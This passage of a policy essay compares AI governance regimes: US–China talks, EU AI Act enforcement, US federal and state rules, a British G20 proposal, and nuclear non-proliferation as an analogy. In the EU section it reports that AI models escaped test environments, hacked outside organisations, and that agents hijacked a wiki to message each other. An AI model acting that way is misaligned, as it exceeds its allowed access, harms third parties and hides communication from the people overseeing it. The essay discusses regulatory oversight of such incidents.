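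Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed Chinese firms. China had used its leverage to win relief from a security rule, the kind of measure Washington usually describes as non-negotiable. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. The White House's summary of the May summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), reportedly includes another Chinese commitment on rare earths.

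The United States has reacted to this pressure much as China reacted to the chip controls. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Coercion seems to push the dominant state to reduce its dependence too, although new mines and refineries also take years to build.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the dialogue lapsed after Trump returned to office. He and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to revive it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they added a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new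 working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The channel is still little more than an intention. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

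The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

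These agreements are unusual compared with the chip deals. The incident channel passes the nationality test because both governments would have the same duty to warn, and neither seems to have used chips to obtain it. It also requires very little, and a government that kept quiet about an accident would probably face no penalty.

### Do near-equals need a hierarchy?

Lake's theory explains little here, because China doesn't accept that the United States has a right to command it. But states have agreed on rules without such a right. After years of dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships, the American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on rules to avoid collisions and on regular meetings to discuss breaches. Although neither could command the other, each kept the rules because it wanted the other to keep them, which is how Keohane expects cooperation to work without a hegemon.

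Agreements that limit weapons are harder, because each side has to see what the other is doing. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A pact that limited training would need inspectors on site or checks in the hardware, and the H20 dispute suggests that China would reject any check that an American company designed alone. Engineers from both countries would probably have to build and examine the hardware checks together, and the checks would have to work on Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

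The American lead in compute could still help. In Gan's model, a follower with less compute needs longer to catch up if it cheats, which gives the leader more time to notice and respond. But this advantage depends on the size of the gap, not on any authority over the follower, and a leader that uses its chips to coerce the follower gives it a reason to close the gap faster.

If the United States and China both required the same tests before a developer released a model, other countries would have no major supplier that offered a way around them. While the two disagree, a country that dislikes American terms can download a Chinese model, or buy from American companies if it dislikes China's terms.

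## The EU AI Act and the rules the United States sets for itself

Unlike the United States, the European Union had less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and it depends heavily on American models. Yet it has written binding safety rules for those models, which it enforces by threatening to fine the companies or shut them out of a market of 450 million people.

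### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language.

Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, tell other businesses what they need to know to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Developers that release a model under an open licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

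Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this riskier class once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. About 3,200 H100 chips could do that much computing in 90 days, if they ran at an assumed 40 per cent of their peak speed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the extra duties:

- test the model by up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
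- assess and reduce systemic risks, which Fortune (2026) reports include loss of control and cyberattacks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

The EU AI Act's rules count as safety rules under the nationality test because they bind Mistral in Paris as much as OpenAI in San Francisco. They also show that a government can use compute to decide whom to regulate without controlling any compute itself. But the European Commission can't see a training run in Texas, so it relies on the developer to notify it.

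A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, because newer models reach the same capability with less compute. The Commission can still place a model below the threshold in the higher-risk class, and it can change the threshold, which it is reviewing.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the Commission could only ask for cooperation. Since then it has had three powers, which Christoph describes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). It can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market.

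The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion. A company that ignores a request for information or refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine up to the same limit. The Commission can also accept a company's promise to fix a problem and make it legally binding.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice".

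Withdrawing a model would be the hardest threat to carry out. European hospitals and businesses would lose a leading model, much as they did in June, but this time because of their own authorities. Chinese open-weight models would be one substitute. But according to Hogue-Spears in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Fines are a more believable threat because they do European users little harm, unless the company responds by leaving.

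Staffing limits the Commission too. Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that the AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more. Christoph adds that few independent experts are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

### How American companies have responded

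Most large American developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions.

Their conduct has been less consistent. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that several major developers were slow to describe their training data. Before August, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access,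 according to Agence Europe. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the new powers began.

The Commission first used those powers to send questions to more than 30 companies around the world, mostly about safety and copyright, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported on 2 September.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during its own tests. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

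Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only asked questions and was studying the replies.

The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could argue that a model already on the market falls outside the exemption even if its developer was still testing it. It could also cite Article 55, which requires companies to reduce systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its use. The Act denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials, so it fits poorly with an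 agent that got out by accident. If the companies successfully claim the exemption, the Act will have little force when a developer first discovers what a new model can do.

Detection is also a problem, because the Commission learned of these incidents from the companies themselves. OpenAI later filed an incident report after its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to send each other messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. Still, OpenAI reported an embarrassing failure to a foreign regulator, which no chip buyer has had to do under American terms.

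### What Washington has threatened

In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and "export restrictions on our highly protected technology and chips" against countries with digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets rules, as Butler reported in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* (2025). He named no country, but the EU has a Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online, and a Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. Days earlier, the European Commission had ruled out negotiating changes to either law in its trade talks with Washington. After the threat, it claimed a "sovereign right" to regulate, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). Canada had given way two months before the threat, dropping its digital tax shortly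 before it was due to begin.

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among them (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump promised an investigation under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices (Hallam, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*, 2026).

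None of these threats mentioned the AI Act. The Washington think tank ITIF argues in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) that the Digital Markets Act unfairly burdens American firms, and Butler lists six companies covered by that law, five of them American. The same complaint would be harder to make about the AI Act, because its main threshold is based on computing operations, though American companies would face the largest fines.

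There is no public evidence that Washington has withheld a chip or a model to change the AI Act, but a threat can influence regulators without being carried out. If the Commission chose a small fine for OpenAI because it feared for Europe's chip supply, outsiders would see the fine but not the reason for it. The June withdrawal made such fears more reasonable because it showed that Washington would cut off allies within hours.

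The chip threat of August 2025 also raises q, the chance of losing supply despite compliance, for governments outside Europe. They could obey every American rule on chips and still lose access because of a tax.

### Why the EU postponed part of the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The main change delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets a loan. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, 2 August 2028.

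Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* reported that the Commission had acted under pressure from the United States, among others. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission itself blamed member states' slow preparations and the needs of companies. European industry also wanted a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

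The content of the amendments suggests that American pressure was not their main cause. The delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's new powers over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began on schedule. The same package gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems that run on their developer's own model, such as ChatGPT, and banned apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. If the EU had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would probably have started by easing the rules for American developers. Pressure may still have helped persuade some officials, but nobody outside the talks can measure how much.

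### What the United States wants from other countries

The Trump administration has opposed international control of AI since its first weeks. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He repeated the point at the Delhi summit in February 2026.

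The US administration has rejected global institutions, but not every agreement. In 2026 it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and spoke of "joint guardrails". But it has not proposed that other countries adopt any safety rule in return for chips.

The Trump administration differed most clearly from the Biden administration in how it treated American developers. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order, including its compute-based reporting rule, on his first day back in office.

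### The June order and the September accord

The US government moved back towards testing in 2026, without making it compulsory. The executive order of 2 June asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order also calls for a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Hogue-Spears points out that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

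A government request can be enough to delay a model's wide release. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners on 26 June because the government asked it to, and released it widely on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down its rival's best models, so the request was hard to refuse.

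The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, goes further. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before the standards for the audits are set.

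American states have gone further than the federal government. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation are small compared with fines under the EU AI Act, which can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

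| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

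A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI. None of the four is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. But the three bills on chip exports and tracking are close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Congress finds it easier to agree on security conditions for foreigners than on safety rules for American companies.

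### The case for light rules at home

Supporters of the American approach argue that rules slow developers down, and that a country that loses its lead also loses its influence over how others build AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who favour joint safety research and common incident reporting, also want democracies to stay ahead, partly because they expect authoritarian governments to hide failures.

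Nobody yet knows which tests predict harm, so a legislature that writes detailed rules now may choose the wrong ones. The EU has already had to postpone part of its law and review its compute threshold. Voluntary schemes are also quick. The GPT-5.6 review came only weeks after the June order and took 13 days, whereas the EU could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until two years after its law entered into force.

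The speed argument is the strongest, but it depends partly on coercion. Developers cooperate with voluntary reviews because the government might otherwise use export controls, as it did against Anthropic. Froman objects that this leaves companies exposed to policymakers' changing views, with few limits on what officials can demand. Allies would also find this approach hard to copy because it relies on informal pressure from the White House, whereas they could adopt the text of Article 55.

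Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, and 346 services had filed by April 2025, according to Hogue-Spears. The system enforces political censorship, but companies know what they have to submit. An American developer, by contrast, can't know how dangerous a model has to be before the government intervenes.

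### What light rules cost abroad

Abroad, the lack of a federal testing law mostly weakens Washington's authority. If Washington asked G42 or a Malaysian company to test its models before release, the company could reply that no federal law requires OpenAI to do so. The request would look like a way to slow competitors down. It would also rest on a policy the next president could revoke in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order.

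Binding rules at home would not end such suspicions. The EU applies the AI Act to its own companies, but that has not made its other digital laws any more acceptable to Washington. A dominant state can also get others to follow its chip rules without binding its own companies. Malaysia told its data centres to obey the November rule even though American companies had an exemption. But self-restraint would change how burdensome a rule feels to those who have to follow it (c in the compliance condition). This matters most for safety rules, because they are costly to follow and breaches are hard to see.

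Light rules can therefore be reasonable at home and still make it harder for the United States to lead abroad. The administration may not mind, since it has shown little interest in leading on safety. This resembles Krasner's account of the United States between the wars, when it had the power to open world markets but chose not to. Since 2024, the U.S. compute lead has grown and federal safety duties have weakened.

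### Britain's plan for a compact

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

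The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so a G20 agreement would cover nearly all of the world's compute and its largest markets. But the group works by consensus, so the United States and China could each weaken anything they dislike. Britain controls little compute and can't penalize either country for refusing to agree. Its main asset is the AI Security Institute, whose staff already test American models.

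Britain has the same weakness as the United States, since it has no binding law on frontier AI. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that a parliamentary committee called for one in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Other governments may wonder why they should commit themselves before Britain does.

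Human control will probably be the easiest part to agree on, because China already uses almost the same words and Washington has accepted the idea for military decisions. Independent checks will be harder because they would let outsiders into a company's laboratories. The American accord could help. If the six companies have working auditors by the time the G20 meets, Britain could ask other countries to match something American companies already do, without asking Washington to accept an international inspector.

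## Nuclear non-proliferation

Export controls on AI chips date from 2022, so it is too early to know whether a supplier's conditions hold for decades. Rules against the spread of nuclear weapons have existed for more than half a century. The United States also led in nuclear technology, which other countries wanted for peaceful purposes, and it pressed them to accept limits on how they used it.

### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

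The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Every other member promised never to acquire any. In exchange, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. Israel, India and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

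The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance with non-proliferation rules. A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure on site. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. The agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as enough for a bomb, and aims to detect within a month if that much fresh material goes missing.

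Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency used to look mainly at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples.

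Nuclear suppliers tightened their own rules after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Since 1992, members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to any country other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless the IAEA can inspect all of that country's nuclear activities. Belfield's plan for chips would work in much the same way.

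### How Gibbons measured closeness to Washington

The treaty's promises don't fully explain why so many states accepted an unequal bargain. Gibbons (2022), in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, attributes their acceptance to decades of American effort. The book tries to explain whether and when states joined the treaty or accepted later additions to it, not whether they then complied.

Gibbons's main variable is a state's "embeddedness" in the American-led order, which she divides into four levels: high, moderate, weak and antagonistic. Sukin (2023), in a review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, explains that a state is embedded when its preferences and values align closely with those of the United States. This measure is looser than Lake's, which counts troops and alliances. It also makes cause and effect hard to separate, because a government that shares American values may oppose the spread of nuclear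 weapons without prompting from Washington.

Gibbons also compared states statistically, using her own dataset of their non-proliferation commitments. Nearly all states belong to the treaty, but many have not accepted the later agreements that strengthen it. The Belfer Center's *The Hegemon's Toolkit*, which summarises this work, reports a significant relationship between affiliation with the American order and commitment to the rules. American pressure could explain this relationship, but so could agreement among like-minded states, so the case studies are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

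### Four tools and eleven cases

Gibbons distinguishes four ways in which the United States tried to win states over. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, gives examples of each:

- low-cost diplomacy, such as messages from American embassies;
- high-cost diplomacy, such as a direct request from one national leader to another;
- positive inducements, such as help with civil nuclear power;
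- coercion, such as a threat to withhold other aid.

She expects a little diplomacy to be enough for highly embedded states. She expects moderately and weakly embedded states to need personal appeals or inducements, and the United States to turn to coercion against antagonistic ones, often without success.

Gibbons tested this on eleven cases, drawn from five countries and three decisions. The political scientist Tom Sauer assesses them in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), which collects reviews and a reply from Gibbons. He accepts seven cases as American successes, counts three as failures and disputes the one about Cuba.

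| Country | Joining the treaty | Making it permanent in 1995 | Accepting the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Success (1976) | Success | Success |
| Indonesia | Success (1979) | Failure | Success |
| Egypt | Success (1981) | Failure | Failure |
| South Africa | Not studied | Success | Not studied |
| Cuba | Disputed (2002) | Not studied | Not a separate case |

Japan, the most embedded of the five, agreed every time, and the failures came from countries less closely tied to Washington. This pattern fits the theory, but five countries are too few to establish it. Michal Onderco, another reviewer, notes that Gibbons relies mostly on American archives, which are better evidence of what American officials thought had persuaded a government than of what actually did.

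The failures of 1995 had few consequences for Washington. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and a majority of its members could make it permanent. Indonesia wanted the United States to commit to a ban on nuclear tests. American diplomats persuaded South Africa, which had influence among countries outside the Cold War blocs, not to support the demand. The American negotiator Tom Graham also travelled to capitals to persuade governments to bind their UN ambassadors, who usually had wide discretion, to an agreed position. The treaty became permanent, and the countries without nuclear weapons received no legally binding commitment in return.

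Close ties to the United States also had less effect when the president was not interested in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan did not ratify it until 1976, six years after it took effect. Gibbons thinks Japan might have ratified sooner if President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had pressed it to. This is a guess, but it suggests that even a close ally may put off a burdensome commitment if the dominant state doesn't seem to care.

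### Private threats against friends

Gibbons argues that coercion was rare, but Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, finds a good deal of it in her evidence. The United States and Canada implied that Japan's supply of nuclear technology would be at risk if it didn't ratify the treaty, and the United States also threatened Egypt and South Africa. Sukin adds that South Korea probably joined partly because the United States threatened in the 1970s to withdraw its military support.

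Gibbons largely accepted the criticism. She wrote that she would now distinguish public from private coercion, because Washington threatened its friends in private and kept public threats for states it was not close to. Friendly states therefore didn't necessarily join out of respect for American authority. Lake's theory and a pure leverage theory both predict that Japan would join, but a private threat makes the leverage explanation more plausible. Likewise, a lack of public threats over chips doesn't show that a government accepted American terms freely.

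Cuba is the main case of coercion against an enemy. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, accused it of developing biological weapons, while the United States was preparing to attack Iraq over similar accusations. In September Cuba announced that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after refusing for more than three decades. Sauer objects that Cuba was then considering nuclear power because of an energy shortage, which would also explain the decision. Gibbons replies that Cuba joined several agreements at once and accepted fuller inspections than it had to. Coercion seems the more likely explanation, but no Cuban document confirms it, and few governments would record that they had given in to pressure.

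### Why successful sanctions are hard to see

Miller's own research examines whether states tried to build nuclear weapons, which is a closer measure of whether they kept the rule. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University argues that the threat of sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons under two conditions. The first is that the threat is credible, which it became in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring the United States to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. The second is that the state depends on the United States through trade, aid or American troops. Miller found that dependent states have been less likely to start weapons programmes since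 those laws passed. By his count, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so between then and 2014.

Sanctions look much less effective if one counts only the cases in which the United States imposed them. In a review of Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), published in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Fuhrmann reports that sanctions stopped a programme already under way in three of 22 such cases, or 14 per cent. They failed, for example, against Pakistan in 1977 and 1978 and against North Korea from 2002.

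A made-up example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. All 20 expect sanctions if they try. The 15 drop the idea before they start, and the other five go ahead. The United States sanctions all five, and one gives up. Sanctions appear to work in only one case out of five, because the 15 governments they could hurt most were never sanctioned, but the policy stopped 16 of the 20.

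Sanctions can still work after they are imposed if the target government had misjudged how likely or how broad they would be. South Korea and Taiwan had started their nuclear programmes before the American laws made punishment likely, and both backed down under pressure. Iraq, and for a time Iran, faced broader international sanctions than they had expected.

Some of the decline may have had other causes. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points to the suppliers' controls, which also began in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann suggests that the treaty itself may account for part of it, though Miller found a similar pattern after allowing for treaty membership. Miller's best evidence is which countries stopped seeking nuclear weapons. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he observes that the recent seekers were all "rogue" states outside the American sphere of influence. If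 supplier controls alone had caused the decline, they should have held back isolated countries at least as much as America's friends.

For compute, this means a count of smuggling cases or cancelled licences understates what the threat of losing access achieves. Nobody can see how many data centre operators turned down a Chinese customer because they feared losing their next chip shipment. But people can use the same argument to excuse any policy that appears to fail. Testing it requires a comparison like Miller's, between dependent and independent states before and after the threat became credible, and the chip controls are too new for that.

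### Sanctions need a way out

Threats have to stop when the other side complies. A government must believe that it can avoid sanctions by giving up its weapons, a requirement that CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) calls crucial but often overlooked. So q must be low in the compliance condition.

Iran shows what happens when q rises. In 2015 it accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that it was complying. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and from 2019 Iran broke the limits one after another. In June 2025, when Iran was enriching far beyond the limits, Israel and the United States bombed sites that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. Malaysia has a similar but milder complaint about its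 chip permits.

Rewards fail for a similar reason if a state gets them whatever it does. Andrew Coe, also writing in Saunders and colleagues' collection, thinks American inducements didn't stop France or Pakistan because both expected to receive them even if they continued their nuclear weapons programs. He concludes that a conditional reward could work as well as a threat, which would support O'Keefe's idea of sharing AI's benefits, provided members could withhold those benefits.

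The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow examined weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that treaty members were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more recent violations by others. This supports Keohane's view that institutions help by showing who is cheating. It also means that an unpunished breach can lead other members to pursue weapons.

### Exceptions for friends

The United States did not apply the rules evenly. In 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and Washington would stop pressing it to join the treaty. The United States also eased its pressure on Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded neighbouring Afghanistan in 1979. Sauer counts nine countries besides the United States that built nuclear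 weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. He concludes that the United States was unable or unwilling to stop seven of them.

India is the most useful comparison for chips because suppliers cut it off for a long time. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, the United States stopped fuelling the reactors it had built at Tarapur, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. India also built reactors of its own design, and it tested more weapons in 1998. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at Washington's urging, exempted India from its rule on inspections. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors, kept the other eight for its own purposes and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

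Nuclear suppliers enforced export restrictions against India for about 34 years without persuading it to give up nuclear weapons, then made an exception once the United States wanted a partner against China. The restrictions slowed India's nuclear industry, but a large country with its own engineers could outlast them. China has far more money and a larger industry than India had.

It is harder to establish whether the exceptions made other states less willing to comply. Miller asks for evidence that American leniency towards Pakistan changed any other state's behaviour, and Gibbons offers little. The clearest example is Egypt, which has long refused the Additional Protocol because Israel remains outside the treaty. Egypt still belongs to the treaty and has no nuclear weapons, so the exception seems to have kept it from accepting a stricter rule without leading it to abandon the existing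 one.

### Disarmament and the ban treaty

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are dissatisfied with the five recognised nuclear powers' progress on disarmament. The world still had about 12,000 nuclear weapons in 2024, more than half a century after the treaty took effect. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members. It took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has signed it. The first Trump administration told countries that had joined that they had made a "strategic error" and should withdraw.

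Lake's theory predicts that such resentment should weaken the rule, because the dominant state exempts itself. The evidence for this is limited. Gibbons found little evidence that promises to disarm had made states more willing to join, and members of the ban treaty say it complements the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sauer and a co-author have argued that states should leave the older treaty, but no group of members has left.

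Miller therefore asks why disarmament should matter more in future. Gibbons answers that frustration has grown and that a weaker United States will find it harder to overcome. She expects trouble when members need to agree on something new. The treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, which is consistent with her view. Bell et al. (2023) also expect the United States to "pay more" for non-proliferation deals as the sources of its influence decline.

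An AI rule that exempted American companies might last in the same way if other states wanted it for their own reasons. But AI rules will need frequent revision as the technology changes, and revisions seem to be the hardest thing to agree on under an unequal bargain.

### How much was due to the United States?

Gibbons rejected three rival explanations as the main reason states joined: their own security, the apparent fairness of the rules, and domestic politics and economics. According to another review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, she defined security too narrowly, as a state's willingness to join if its neighbours did. Egypt also wanted American military aid, and Japan received stronger promises of American protection. These are security reasons too, and they look much like Lake's bargain of protection for obedience.

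Onderco thinks the rules reflect a broad consensus. European governments helped make the treaty permanent and joined in pressing Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory. Sukin cites research showing that Mexico and other countries without nuclear weapons made the original bargain more attractive. Gibbons agrees that most states benefit from the treaty. American power may have mattered most for persuading hesitant governments and adding new rules, since many other governments needed little persuading.

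Coe and Jane Vaynman offer the most important rival explanation, that Washington and Moscow enforced the rules together. If the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would have helped its own friends do the same. Neither side would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over countries that could then defend themselves, so they were better off stopping everyone. President Kennedy, for example, worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with weapons.

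Gibbons replies that the United States did more for non-proliferation than the Soviet Union, particularly in later decades. That is probably right for the 1995 extension and the Additional Protocol, but American diplomacy would hardly have brought East Germany or Bulgaria into the treaty in 1968. If the Soviet Union had offered weapons technology to any country that disliked American terms, American sanctions would have been a much weaker threat.

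### Weapons rules and reactor safety

Most of these rules are closer to security conditions than to safety rules, because they allow only five countries to have nuclear weapons. Nuclear energy also has ordinary safety rules, meant to prevent reactor accidents, but the dominant state has done much less to enforce them.

In 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each member reports on its own reactors, and the others question it at regular meetings, but the convention sets no penalties. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have pushed operators to bring old reactors closer to new standards. The United States and Russia opposed it, and in 2015 members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

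The European Union enforced a costly reactor safety rule without controlling the supply of reactors or fuel. It made Lithuania agree, as a condition of membership, to close its two Chernobyl-type reactors, which supplied most of the country's electricity. Lithuania joined in 2004 and shut the second reactor at the end of 2009. Bulgaria and Slovakia also closed old Soviet-designed reactors, and the EU helped pay for the work. The EU could enforce the rule because the three countries wanted membership more than the electricity, and because inspectors could easily see whether a reactor was running.

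### Uranium and chips

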